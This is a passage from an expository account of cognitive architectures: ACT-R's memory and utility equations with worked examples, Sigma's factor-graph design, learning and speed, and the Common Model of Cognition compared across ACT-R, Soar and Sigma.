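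The strength of a link depends on how many facts share the cue, a number that psychologists call its *fan*:

*Sⱼ* = *S* − ln(fan*ⱼ*)

*S* is a constant, often about 2. A cue with a fan of one is linked to a single fact and raises its activation strongly. The larger the fan, the less the cue raises each fact's activation.

The base level comes from the times at which the person used the fact:

*B* = ln(Σ *tₖ*^(−*d*))

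*tₖ* is the time in seconds since use number *k*, and *d* is the decay rate, normally 0.5. Each use adds to the total, but its contribution shrinks over time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose someone has been told that the parcel is in the garage, and used this fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. The three uses contribute 1, 0.32 and 0.10, which add up to 1.42, whose natural logarithm is 0.35. The question "Is the parcel in the garage?" then supplies two cues, "parcel" and "garage", each with a weight of one half. If this is the only fact linked to either word, each link has a strength of 2, and the fact's activation is 0.35 + 2 = 2.35. If each word is linked to three facts, each strength falls to 2 − ln 3 = 0.90, and activation is 1.25.

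Two more equations turn activation into behaviour. Activation varies randomly from moment to moment, and a model can retrieve a chunk only if its activation is above a threshold, *τ*. With *s* standing for the amount of noise,

probability of retrieval = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* − *τ*)/*s*))

retrieval time = *F*·e^(−*A*)

The table completes the example with *F* at 1 second, a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.4. Anderson and colleagues used these values together in one of their models.

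| | One fact per cue | Three facts per cue |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Added by the cues | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Activation | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| Probability of retrieval | 97% | 65% |
| Retrieval time | 0.10 s | 0.29 s |

According to the equations, the second retrieval takes three times as long as the first. When the weights add up to one, tripling the fan of every cue lowers activation by ln 3, which triples the retrieval time.

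If the person does not use the fact for another 100 seconds, the base level falls to −1.33, and the probability of retrieval drops to 31% with one fact per cue and 3% with three. The three uses are now 101, 110 and 200 seconds old and contribute 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, so the most recent use, which had contributed far more than the others, has lost nearly all its advantage. Soon after learning, activation depends mainly on how recently the fact was last used, and later it depends more on how many times the fact has been used. With evenly spaced practice, doubling the number of uses adds about 0.35 to the base level, which cuts retrieval time by about 29%.

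A failed retrieval also takes time. The model's rules can respond to it only after the time needed to retrieve a chunk exactly at the threshold, which is 0.37 seconds with these settings. The threshold and *F* differ a good deal between models, which gives modellers some freedom to fit their data. Anderson and colleagues limit this freedom with a regularity from earlier models, *F* = 0.35·e^*τ*. Retrieval at the threshold then always takes about 0.35 seconds, so choosing either the threshold or *F* fixes the other.

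Often several chunks match a request. ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest activation at that moment, so it can fail to retrieve a memory well above the threshold because another is more active. Taatgen and colleagues also describe *partial matching*, in which ACT-R can retrieve a chunk that does not quite fit the request. The mismatch lowers the chunk's activation, but by less when the mismatched values are similar. Their example is arithmetic with letters, in which F + 3 = I because I is three letters after F. A model trying to recall F + 3 may retrieve F + 2 = H, since 2 is close to 3, and give the wrong answer. Near matches can be useful in tasks that need less precision, and models of decision-making use them to choose by recalling similar past cases.

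### Why memory might follow these equations

The word "rational" in ACT-R's full name refers to *rational analysis*, a method that Anderson developed around 1990. Researchers using it first work out the best solution to a mental task, given the demands of the environment. According to Ritter and colleagues, this narrows the search for mechanisms, because many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour and the assumption that the mind performs well rules some of them out.

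Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, reason that no system can keep a vast store of items instantly available, so a good memory system makes the items its owner is most likely to need now the easiest to retrieve. It would consider memories in order of that likelihood, and stop when the effort of considering the next one exceeded its probability of being needed multiplied by the gain from finding it. ACT-R's retrieval threshold corresponds to this stopping point.

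The same reasoning leads to a prediction about time. If memories are considered in order of their *odds* of being needed (the probability that a person will need them divided by the probability that they will not), the time to reach one depends on how many others have higher odds. Most memories have odds close to zero and a few have high odds. Anderson and Schooler assume that the number of memories with odds *x* falls off as *x*^(−*k*), so the number with odds above *q* is proportional to *q*^(−(*k*−1)). In many distributions of this kind, such as the sizes of firms, *k* is about 2, which would make retrieval time inversely proportional to the odds. ACT-R's time equation has the same form if activation is the logarithm of the odds, because *F*·e^(−*A*) is then *F* divided by the odds. Adding the base level to the effect of the cues corresponds to multiplying the odds from past use by a factor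 for the current context. The derivation does not require the mind to check memories one by one, and Anderson and Schooler prefer a version in which many compete at once.

To find out how past use predicts future need, they studied three records of demands on memory: the words in *New York Times* headlines from 1986 and 1987, the words that adults spoke to children in recorded conversations, and the senders of Anderson's e-mail from March 1985 to December 1989. A headline containing "Qaddafi", for example, requires the reader to recall who he is. For each source, they took a window of 100 days, or 100 utterances for the speech, and calculated the probability that an item would appear on the next day or in the next utterance.

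A word that had appeared in the headlines on a certain proportion of the past 100 days had about the same probability of appearing on day 101. For speech to children the probability was 0.76 times the past proportion, and for e-mail it was 0.9 times. The odds that an item would reappear also fell as a power function of the time since it last appeared, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. A power function loses a smaller fraction in each successive period, whereas an exponential function loses the same fraction every period. Human forgetting also follows a power function. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for nonsense syllables in the 1880s, and his data fit a power function closely but do not fit an exponential one.

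Anderson and Schooler accept that the likeness between memory and the environment could be a coincidence, though they believe that memory takes its form from the environment. Ebbinghaus's forgetting had an exponent of 0.126, far below those of the three environmental sources. They correctly reply that need odds and measures of recall can both follow power functions without sharing an exponent, so the evidence supports the shape of the curve but does little to establish its steepness. ACT-R uses a decay rate of 0.5 because that value has worked in many models.

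ACT-R also left out part of what Anderson and Schooler found. When people study something twice and take a test soon afterwards, they do better if the two sessions were close together. If the test comes much later, they do better if the sessions were further apart. Words and e-mail senders recurred in the same pattern. One possible reason is that a name that appears several times in quick succession and then disappears probably belonged to a passing story. Anderson and Schooler modeled the pattern by making each use decay faster if it came soon after the previous one. ACT-R's standard equation gives every use the same decay rate, so if the last session is fixed, moving the earlier one closer to it always raises activation. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, therefore treats ACT-R's account of spacing as partial.

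The link to odds is also an assumption. Anderson and colleagues write that, in developing ACT-R, they "assumed that base-level activation would track log odds". Either way, activation measures how useful a memory is likely to be, not whether it is true. Taatgen and colleagues point out that useful knowledge is usually true, while true knowledge need not be useful. A model may well recall a mistaken sum it has used often instead of a correct one it has used once.

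### Choosing between rules

Several rules may match the buffers at once, and ACT-R fires the one with the highest *utility*. In 2004 Anderson and colleagues defined it as

*U* = *PG* − *C*

*P* is the estimated probability that the model will reach its goal if it fires this rule, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost. *G* and *C* are in units of time, so *G* is roughly the number of seconds the goal is worth.

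Utility varies randomly, as activation does, so the best rule wins most often but not every time. The probability of choosing rule *i* is

e^(*Uᵢ*/*t*) / Σ e^(*Uⱼ*/*t*)

where the sum covers all the rules that match, and *t* sets the amount of noise, typically about 0.5.

Suppose a child can answer 4 + 6 either by recalling the sum or by counting on their fingers. Recall works 70% of the time and takes 2 seconds, counting works 90% of the time and takes 6.5 seconds, and the answer is worth 20 seconds. The utility of recall is 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, and that of counting is 0.9 × 20 − 6.5 = 11.5, so the child recalls 73% of the time and counts 27%. If the answer becomes more important and is worth 30 seconds, the utilities are 19 and 20.5, and the child counts 95% of the time. As in Soar, some randomness in the choice lets the model discover that an estimate was wrong.

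The model learned *P* by counting successes and failures. Each rule started with some imaginary experience so that a single trial could not push the estimate to 0 or 1. A rule that began with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and then succeeded, would have an estimate of 2/3. The model learned costs in much the same way.

This method made no distinction between a small reward and a large one, since both counted as a success. ACT-R has since replaced it with a single number for each rule, which changes when a reward arrives:

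*U*(new) = *U* + *α*(*R* − *U*)

According to *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014), ACT-R's utility learning equation derives from the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. The modeller writes special rules that recognise a successful state and trigger a reward. The reward is measured in units of time and represents the effort a person would be willing to put in to get it. The learning rate *α* is 0.2 by default, according to *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025).

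*R* is the *effective* reward, which is the reward minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward, so the new equation takes account of time. Suppose the rules for recalling and for counting both have a utility of 5, and a correct answer brings a reward of 10. If the recall rule fired 2 seconds before the reward, its effective reward is 8, and its utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6. If the counting rule fired 6 seconds before the reward, its effective reward is 4, and its utility falls to 4.8, so the model is now less likely to try counting even though it produced the right answer.

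Laird notes that each reward in ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward, whereas Soar passes value back one move at a time. ACT-R's method spreads credit sooner, but it also credits rules that fired and made no difference. In both systems, when rules compute the reward, someone may have to write new reward rules for a new kind of task.

### Turning facts into rules

Practice also gives a model new rules, through *production compilation*. When two rules fire one after the other, ACT-R tries to combine them into a single rule that does the work of both. Niels Taatgen and Anderson developed the mechanism. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a memory experiment in which participants learn to respond to a word with a number, such as 7 for "vanilla". At first the model uses two general rules:

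1. If the task is to recall a word's partner, and the model is attending to a word, request the partner from declarative memory.
2. If the partner has arrived in the retrieval buffer, type it.

When "vanilla" appears, the first rule sends the request, declarative memory supplies the pair vanilla–7, and the second rule types 7. Compilation builds the retrieved fact into the new rule:

*If the task is to recall a word's partner, and the model is attending to "vanilla", type 7.*

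The new rule covers only this word, but it needs no retrieval. If retrieval takes 290 ms, the original route takes 390 ms from the start of the first rule to the end of the second, while the new rule takes 50 ms. The new rule also works even if the memory of the pair has faded below the threshold.

The model does not switch to the new rule immediately, because the old first rule still matches whenever "vanilla" appears and the two compete on utility. In the 2004 version, a new rule starts with an estimated probability of success of zero, so it has no chance of winning. Each time the old pair fires, the model creates the same rule again, and the estimate moves a twentieth of the remaining distance towards that of the old first rule. It gets halfway after 14 repetitions and nine-tenths of the way after 45. The estimated cost adjusts in a similar way. Once the two rules have about the same estimated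 probability of success, the new rule's lower cost gives it the advantage. In the current version, the rule starts with a low utility, and each repetition raises it.

Adopting learned rules slowly fits the way people acquire skills and prevents one accidental sequence from becoming a habit. A Soar model, however, uses a rule as soon as it learns it. Laird reports that researchers who wanted Soar to match human skill learning closely had to change the architecture so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

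Compilation may also explain how people follow instructions. A model can store a task's instructions as facts and use general rules to retrieve and carry out each step. Performance is slow at first because every step requires a retrieval. With practice, compilation builds the steps into rules that perform the task directly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that participants make this change during the warm-up trials that experimenters usually discard.

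ACT-R cannot combine some pairs of rules. If the first rule triggers the visual module to identify a word and the second responds to that word, a combined rule would have to respond before the module had identified it. Even after extensive practice, a model still has to look at the screen and move its fingers.

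## How does Sigma reason, learn and choose with a single graph?

ACT-R has one set of equations for recalling facts, another for choosing between rules, and a separate process for making new rules. Soar has separate memories for rules, facts and experiences. Sigma is designed to do all of this with one network and one procedure for calculating with it.

### Four aims and one hypothesis

Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun (2017), in *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System*, set out four aims for the project:

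- *Grand unification*. Sigma should cover perception, movement and emotion as well as thinking.
- *Generic cognition*. It should serve both for modelling people and for building artificial agents.
- *Functional elegance*. A wide range of abilities should come from a few general mechanisms working together.
- *Sufficient efficiency*. It should run fast enough for real-time use and for large experiments.

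Functional elegance accounts for most of the differences between Sigma and Soar. In his memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) recalls reading a paper on factor graphs about a decade after he stopped working on Soar. He calls this a true "aha moment", after which he began to build an architecture on factor graphs.

Sigma is based on what Rosenbloom called the *graphical architecture hypothesis*, that the best way forward is to combine what researchers have learned about cognitive architectures with graphical models. In these models, one procedure, passing messages around a network, can reproduce methods that engineers invented separately. Rosenbloom's tutorial slides, *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture/System* (2014), list among these methods Kalman filters (used to track moving objects), the Viterbi algorithm (used to find the likeliest sequence of hidden states) and the matching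 of production rules. This breadth helps with unification and elegance, and the methods are efficient. The hypothesis has less to do with generic cognition, for which Sigma relies more on lessons from architectures that researchers had already compared with people.

### Factor graphs and message passing

A *factor graph* represents a large function as a product of smaller ones. Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations*, illustrate it with a function of three variables:

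*f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (2*x* + *y*)(*y* + *z*)

The graph has a *variable node* for each of *x*, *y* and *z*, and a *factor node* for each bracket. Links join each factor to the variables it uses:

*x* — (2*x* + *y*) — *y* — (*y* + *z*) — *z*

Suppose an agent observes that *x* = 2 and *z* = 3, and needs to know how strongly this supports each possible value of *y*. Sigma calculates this by sending messages along the links. A message is a function that assigns a number to every possible value of a variable.

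1. The message from *x* has the value 1 at *x* = 2 and 0 everywhere else. The message from *z* has the value 1 at *z* = 3 and 0 everywhere else.
2. The first factor node multiplies the message from *x* by its own function, 2*x* + *y*, and adds up the results over all values of *x*. Every term except *x* = 2 is zero, so the sum is 4 + *y*. The node sends this to *y*.
3. The second factor node does the same with *z* and sends *y* + 3.
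4. The node for *y* multiplies the two messages, one value at a time.

| *y* | Message 4 + *y* | Message *y* + 3 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 0.48 |

If *y* can only be 0, 1 or 2, dividing each product by their total, 62, turns them into probabilities.

Splitting the function saves a lot of work. If each variable had 100 possible values, a full table of *f* would have a million entries, while the tables for the two factors would have 10,000 each. Sigma can process the factors separately because the first does not involve *z* and the second does not involve *x*.

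This is the *summary product algorithm*. The "summary" is the step in which a factor node removes a variable that the next node does not need. The node can add up the values, as here, to get the total support for each value of *y*, or keep only the largest to get the best single combination of *x*, *y* and *z*. The results are exact if the graph has no loops. If it has loops, messages can travel round and affect themselves, so the results are approximate.

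Every message and factor has the same format: Sigma divides the range of each variable into regions and gives each region a number or a sloping line. In one of Rosenbloom's examples, the probability assigned to a walking frame's weight rises in a straight line up to 10 units and then falls to zero at 20. Symbols are a special case of this format. The fact that an object is brown, for example, is a function with the value 1 for brown and 0 for every other colour. Facts, probabilities and images can therefore all pass through the same network.

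### Predicates and conditionals

Modellers write *predicates* and *conditionals*, which Sigma translates into the nodes and links of its graph. A predicate is a relation, such as "*p* is after *q*" or "object *o* has colour *c*", and working memory holds its current contents as a function. A conditional is a generalised rule that connects predicates. It can contain three kinds of pattern, called conditions, actions and condacts.

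Conditions and actions work like the two halves of a production rule, such as "if *p* is after *q*, and *q* is after *r*, then *p* is after *r*". Suppose working memory records that Wednesday is after Tuesday and that Tuesday is after Monday, each as a 1 in a grid of days. Sigma multiplies the two conditions for every combination of *p*, *q* and *r*, and the product is 1 only when *p* is Wednesday, *q* is Tuesday and *r* is Monday. The conclusion does not mention *q*, so Sigma removes it by taking the maximum over its values, which leaves a 1 at "Wednesday is after Monday". The rule has now fired, using the same multiply-and-summarise step as in the example with *x*, *y* and *z*. Messages run only from the conditions to the actions, so the conclusion does not affect the facts it came from.

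*Condacts* combine the roles of condition and action, and messages pass through them in both directions. Probabilistic reasoning needs this, because the same knowledge may have to answer opposite questions. The tutorial's example is a table of how likely each colour is for four kinds of thing:

| | Silver | Brown | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking frame | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
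| Dog | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Human | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the agent knows that the object is a dog, messages flow along the "dog" row, and brown gets a probability of 0.70. If it knows only that the object is brown, messages flow back up the "brown" column. If all four categories were equally likely at the start, the object is then a table with probability 0.43, a dog with 0.32, a human with 0.23 and a walking frame with 0.02.

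Ustun and colleagues used condacts in a shoplifting simulation. A virtual thief enters an unfamiliar shop and has to learn where the shelves are while estimating its own position from unreliable readings, a problem roboticists call simultaneous localisation and mapping. One pair of conditionals links the thief's position, its distance from an object and the object's place on the map. Seeing a shelf improves the map if the thief is fairly sure of its own position, and improves its estimate of that position if it is fairly sure where the shelf is.

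Sigma uses one graph for both rules and probabilities, but its rules depend on one-way links, while standard factor graphs have only two-way links. It is not clear what the one-way links mean mathematically. *Toward an Idiomatic Framework for Cognitive Robotics* (Damgaard, Pedersen and Bak, 2021) notes that Sigma's own developers give them "a less clear status" and treats them as a simple device for controlling the flow of information.

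### The cycle and the choice of operator

Sigma's cognitive cycle has five phases:

1. Input. Information from the senses enters perceptual buffers.
2. Graph solution. Messages pass through the network until they stop changing. Rules fire, facts come back from memory and perception interprets the input, all within this phase.
3. Decision. Sigma updates working memory and selects an operator.
4. Learning. Sigma adjusts the functions stored in its long-term memory.
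5. Output. Sigma carries out the selected action.

Sigma chooses an operator using a special predicate, *Selected*, which holds a number for each operator in the current state. Conditionals supply these numbers during graph solution. Sigma usually takes the operator with the highest number, but a modeller can instead have it choose at random in proportion to the numbers, so that operators rated 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are chosen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Sigma chooses by these numbers alone, whereas Soar compares symbolic preferences first and uses numbers only to choose among the operators that remain.

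A single cycle gives *reactive* behaviour, such as recognising an object. A series of cycles gives *deliberative* behaviour, in which Sigma selects and applies one operator after another. Sigma has been tested on the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three tray with eight numbered tiles and one gap. It represents the board as a function over horizontal position, vertical position and tile, and a move shifts the edges of a tile's region by one unit. Sigma handles mental images in the same way, whereas Soar has a separate module for them. At the deliberative level, though, Sigma only follows the path that its knowledge supports and does not search.

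Search requires the third level, *reflective* processing, in which Sigma responds to an impasse by creating a substate, as Soar does. Rosenbloom's tutorial defines three types of impasse:

- None. No operator has a rating above zero.
- Tie. Two or more operators share the highest rating, and that rating is below 1. A rating of 1 means "best", so if several operators have it, Sigma simply picks one.
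- No change. The same operator stays selected for more than one decision.

To search, Sigma combines a tie with a no-change impasse and simulates each move in turn, much as Soar does with the water jugs.

### One long-term memory in place of three

All of Sigma's long-term knowledge consists of conditionals and the functions attached to them. Rules, facts and experiences differ because of how a modeller writes these conditionals and functions.

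The table of colours is already a small memory for facts. Rosenbloom adds similar functions for number of legs, weight, and whether the thing is alive and can move. The cues "alive" and "four legs" send messages to the category, where "dog" comes out as most likely, and messages from the category then fill in the missing features, such as brown and able to move. This is a *naive Bayes classifier*, which assumes that the features are independent once the category is known.

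Episodic memory uses the same design, with time as the category. At each decision, Sigma stores the contents of its state predicates under that cycle's number. To recall an experience, it finds the time whose stored features best match the present situation, then retrieves all the other features from that time. Here it summarises by taking the maximum, so the features come from one episode rather than a blend of several.

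Sigma also learns how likely each past moment is to be useful. Each new cycle takes a share of the probability from older moments, and recalling a moment restores some of its probability. Rosenbloom writes that this "mimics base-level activation" in ACT-R. The resemblance is partial because the probability of old moments decays exponentially rather than as a power function, so a model of human forgetting would need a different curve.

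Sigma's claim to be simpler than an architecture with separate modules is easier to defend for its underlying machinery than for a complete agent. An agent also needs conditionals to produce each kind of memory, and Rosenbloom acknowledges in *Lessons from Mapping Sigma onto the Standard Model of the Mind* that these must be either learned or innate. If they are innate, he writes, there is only a fine distinction between this knowledge and part of a built-in module. In practice, Sigma generates the conditionals for episodic memory automatically from templates, which a complete agent therefore needs as well.

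### Learning by gradient descent

Sigma has one learning mechanism, a form of *gradient descent*, which improves a function through many small adjustments. The messages that arrive at a factor node while Sigma solves the graph show which values the rest of the network supports. Sigma subtracts the average from this feedback, multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds it to the function.

Suppose an agent with the table above sees another brown dog, and the learning rate is 0.1. The feedback for silver, brown and white is 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average of one third and multiplying by 0.1 gives changes of −0.033, +0.067 and −0.033. The dog's probabilities move from 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 to about 0.02, 0.77 and 0.22. Sigma also smooths the function, which this example leaves out. Messages already travel in both directions, so Sigma needs no separate phase to propagate the feedback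 through the network.

Reinforcement learning uses the same mechanism with some added knowledge. Soar has a built-in formula for updating an operator's value. In Sigma, one conditional adds the reward to the discounted value the agent expects from its new position. Other conditionals use the result as feedback for two functions, which give the value of each position and of each operator there. The agent learns a probability for every possible value, not just a single estimate.

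Ustun and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so each move is equally likely to end in any of three neighbouring squares. Reaching the goal earned 12 points and falling in lost 8. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent struggled to find a path. The researchers then let it learn where its moves tended to lead and where the holes were, and added rules that made risky moves less likely. It then reached the goal 79% of the time. The rules and the learned values worked together without any special connection because both were parts of the same graph.

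Sigma can also measure surprise by comparing a function before and after learning updates it. Ustun and colleagues built an agent that had to find an item in an unfamiliar place without instructions on how to search. If it could not see the item, it went to the most surprising object in view, or, if it had visited everything in view, to one of the least familiar areas. It always found the item, though the search could take much longer than one designed for the task.

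Later work extended Sigma to neural networks. Sigma represents the connections between two layers as a relation between pairs of units, and the number attached to each pair is the connection's weight. It uses the same product-and-summary step to multiply the units' activity by the weights and add up the results. To train networks with several layers, the developers added a measure of how correct the current values are.

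Sigma still cannot learn new rules, because gradient descent changes the numbers in existing functions but does not create conditionals. In his memoir, Rosenbloom describes repeated failed attempts over several years to build a version of Soar's chunking. Unlike Soar, a Sigma agent that resolves a tie by simulating moves therefore has no general way to turn the answer into a rule that would let it respond at once the next time.

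### The cost in speed

Sigma aims for about 50 ms per cycle, but in 2012 it was far from that on anything complicated. In *Towards a 50 msec Cognitive Cycle in a Graphical Architecture*, Rosenbloom measured three tasks on a desktop computer: recalling a fact from a small memory, the Eight Puzzle, and a navigation task that combined perception, localisation and decision-making.

| Task | Time per cycle | Messages per cycle | Messages after improvements | Rounds if sent in parallel |
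|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact memory | 55 ms | 564 | 224 | 26 |
| Eight Puzzle | 872 ms | 1,459 | 602 | 33 |
| Navigation | 2,288 ms | 3,635 | 391 | 76 |

Sigma took nearly eight seconds to solve one Eight Puzzle problem in nine cycles, which should have taken less than half a second. Navigation was 46 times too slow.

Rosenbloom reduced the number of messages by having Sigma keep those from the previous cycle if nothing that affected them had changed, and delay each message until those that might alter it had been sent. The slowest of the three tasks was then about six times over the target. The last column comes from a simulation in which all waiting messages travel at once. At half a millisecond per round, even navigation would take only 38 ms, but Rosenbloom had not run Sigma on parallel hardware, where communication between processors would add some time. In 2017 he reported that Sigma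 still missed the target on complex tasks.

A slow program can still simulate human timing, because a modeller can count each cycle as 50 ms however long the computer takes. Speed matters more for virtual characters that have to respond to people, and for experiments with many trials. Sigma's memory slows it further, because it reprocesses its whole record of past episodes in every cycle.

Damgaard and colleagues admire Sigma's layered design but think it is too closely tied to one message-passing algorithm, which prevents it from using newer and faster ways of calculating with probabilities. They also argue that Sigma needs separate phases only because the algorithm requires the graph to stay fixed while messages pass. They propose building architectures on probabilistic programs instead, which can contain their own loops and branches.

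### The state of the project

Sigma has always had a small team, mainly Rosenbloom, his colleague Volkan Ustun, and a few doctoral students, programmers and interns, whereas Soar had a community of more than a hundred researchers by the early 1990s. Rosenbloom wrote Sigma in the programming language Lisp. In 2014, running it in full required a paid version of the software, and the team had not yet released the code openly because it lacked proper documentation.

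The project's list of papers, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Recent Publications*, has entries on Sigma for every year from 2009 to 2019 and none after. Members of the group have since worked on faster versions in other languages. In 2021, Jincheng Zhou and Ustun published a design for a Python version meant to handle continuous quantities better and perhaps support a form of chunking. Its code page, *PySigma* by TownesZhou, lists no finished releases.

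Rosenbloom retired in 2022. He writes in his memoir that "my history with Sigma likely ends here", although he still sees untapped potential in it and leaves any further work to others. Ustun, whom the institute names as the research lead, has turned to other methods, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, to teach virtual characters basic behaviour. The hope is that Sigma's richer abilities will be useful to them later.

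## Where do the three agree, and where do they differ?

Rosenbloom's work on Sigma also contributed to a joint theory that researchers are still developing. In 2017 he, Laird and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, published an outline of the structure they believe all human-like minds share. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind, after the standard model of particle physics. Stocco, Laird and colleagues (2018) explain in *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind* that it became the Common Model of Cognition after advice from researchers at a symposium. Unlike an architecture, the Common Model is not a runnable program. Rosenbloom writes that it includes only points on which the field has a consensus, though not necessarily a unanimous one.

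### What the Common Model claims

The model has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory. Working memory connects them, and each cycle runs as follows:

1. Perception and declarative memory put their results into buffers in working memory.
2. Procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action.
3. The action changes working memory. The change may start a retrieval or a movement, or direct perception towards something.
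4. The other parts work at their own pace while the next cycle begins.

Complex behaviour comes from long sequences of these 50 ms cycles, so the model has no separate part for planning or language. Learning is an automatic side effect of this processing. It compiles new rules, adjusts the value of actions according to reward, and adds to declarative memory.

The three researchers also agreed that memories consist of symbols joined into structures, with numbers attached, such as how recently the agent used a fact. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a system for manipulating symbols is all that intelligence requires. Rosenbloom explains that such a system could do arithmetic on these numbers in principle, but not within 50 ms unless the architecture handled numbers directly.

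The model does not specify how any part works. ACT-R's activation equations and Soar's preferences are both compatible with it.

Critics doubt that the agreement proves much. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question the standard of evidence for convergence. They have a point, since all three systems descend partly from Newell's work and share some of his assumptions. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) criticises the comparison with physics, because the Common Model has no equivalent of the symmetry laws that physicists use to make predictions, and researchers have not agreed how detailed the list of its elements should be.

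### Differences that change the predictions

| | ACT-R | Soar | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers with one chunk each | A network of any size | A function for each predicate |
| One step | One rule fires | Many rules propose, compare and apply one operator | Messages settle, then Sigma selects one operator |
| When knowledge runs out | No automatic response | Impasse and substate | Impasse and substate |
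| New rules | Combine two rules; take over after repeated learning | Summarise a whole substate; work at once | None |
| Long-term memory | Rules and one declarative memory | Rules, semantic memory and episodic memory | One graph |

Laird thinks the organisation of working memory is perhaps the most fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar. ACT-R predicts that a task with more partial results will take longer and go wrong more often, even if every step is easy. Soar predicts neither effect. It can delete items from working memory when their activation falls too low, but modellers rarely use this option.

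The architectures also differ in how much they can do in one step. If a conclusion depends on a chain of four inferences, an ACT-R model that makes each one with a separate rule needs at least 200 ms. Soar's elaboration rules can run through the same chain within a single cycle. A Soar agent can also have a rule that proposes an action without having rules for choosing it or carrying it out, and can learn each of these separately. An ACT-R rule combines the conditions for an action with the action itself.

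Soar and ACT-R adopt new rules differently, so a Soar model can improve abruptly after a single success, while an ACT-R model improves gradually.

Laird suggests a hybrid with Soar's operators, a small working memory and perhaps one extra buffer to describe an impasse. He leaves open whether the hybrid could still do everything Soar does and whether it would match human limits.

Sigma differs from the Common Model, which has separate procedural and declarative memories, each with its own kind of learning. Rosenbloom argues that Sigma's single graph would be hard to tell apart from separate modules by observing behaviour, because its forms of memory and learning also work at the same time within one cycle. The choice between the two designs therefore depends more on simplicity than on any existing experiment. He adds that human memory may be more varied than the Common Model allows. For example,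 Sigma's models of speech use a form of memory that mixes the procedural and declarative kinds.

### One sum in two architectures

Suppose a modeller builds a simple model in ACT-R and another in Soar to add 367 and 458. The numbers stay on a screen, but the models may not write anything down and have to say the whole answer at the end. Both retrieve sums such as 7 + 8 = 15 from long-term memory. The ACT-R model works on one column at a time in its imaginal buffer, and keeps its place and the carry in its goal buffer. It might go through these steps:

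1. Ones. One rule requests 7 + 8. Another receives 15, records a 5 and notes the carry.
2. Tens. A rule clears the imaginal buffer, which sends the 5 to declarative memory, and requests 6 + 5. The next rule receives 11 and requests 11 + 1. A third receives 12, records a 2 and notes the carry.
3. Hundreds. Three more rules send the 2 to declarative memory, look up 3 + 4 and 7 + 1, and record an 8.
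4. Answer. One rule says "eight hundred" and requests the tens digit. The next says "twenty" and requests the ones digit, and the last says "five".

The Soar model selects an operator called "add this column". No rule can apply it directly, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate. There, one operator looks up 7 + 8, and another passes the 5 and the carry back to the original state. The model adds the tens and hundreds columns the same way, with one more operator each to add the carry. The digits of the answer stay in working memory, so a single operator can say the whole answer.

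| | ACT-R | Soar, first attempt | Soar, same sum again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Retrievals | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Time, without reading or speech | about 1.25 s | about 0.75 s | about 0.2 s |

The times assume that each ACT-R retrieval takes a tenth of a second and that each Soar retrieval fits within a cycle. Soar needs more cycles at first because each impasse uses one. With chunking on, it learns a rule from each substate, so on the second attempt it needs one operator per column and one to give the answer. ACT-R's second attempt takes nearly as long as its first because its new rules start with low utility.

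The models also make different mistakes. The ACT-R model has to recall the 5 that it stored in the ones column. With the settings used earlier for the parcel in the garage, and one fact per cue, it succeeds 92% of the time after one second but only 41% after ten, so an interruption could easily make it forget the digit. It might also recall a digit from an earlier sum, or retrieve 6 + 4 in place of 6 + 5 and answer 815. The Soar model would still have the digit after ten minutes. Its mistakes come from faulty knowledge. Without a rule for adding the carry, for example, it will answer 715 every time.

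However, ACT-R's predictions depend partly on the modeller's choices. A buffer holds one chunk, but the modeller decides how many slots the chunk has. If one chunk had room for all three digits of the answer, the model would not need to retrieve the 5 or the 2, and could not forget them. The modeller also put the carry in the goal buffer, so this model cannot forget it.

### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

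If the Common Model describes human minds, its parts and connections should correspond to something in the brain. Stocco and colleagues tested this in 2018 on brain scans from four tasks, with 24 to 28 people in each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from reporting the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows to solving visual puzzles from a standard reasoning test.

They matched each part of the model to a brain region: perception to the visual cortex, action to the motor cortex, working memory to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, long-term memory to the hippocampus and medial temporal lobe, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia. They then used *dynamic causal modelling*, a method that estimates how strongly activity in one region drives activity in another. In its simplest form the equation is

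d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* + *Cx*

Here *y* is the activity in each region, *x* is the sequence of events in the task, and *C* describes how those events affect the regions. *A* contains the strengths of the connections. Each theory specifies which connections exist, and the method estimates their strengths from the scans. A Bayesian comparison then ranks the theories by how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity.

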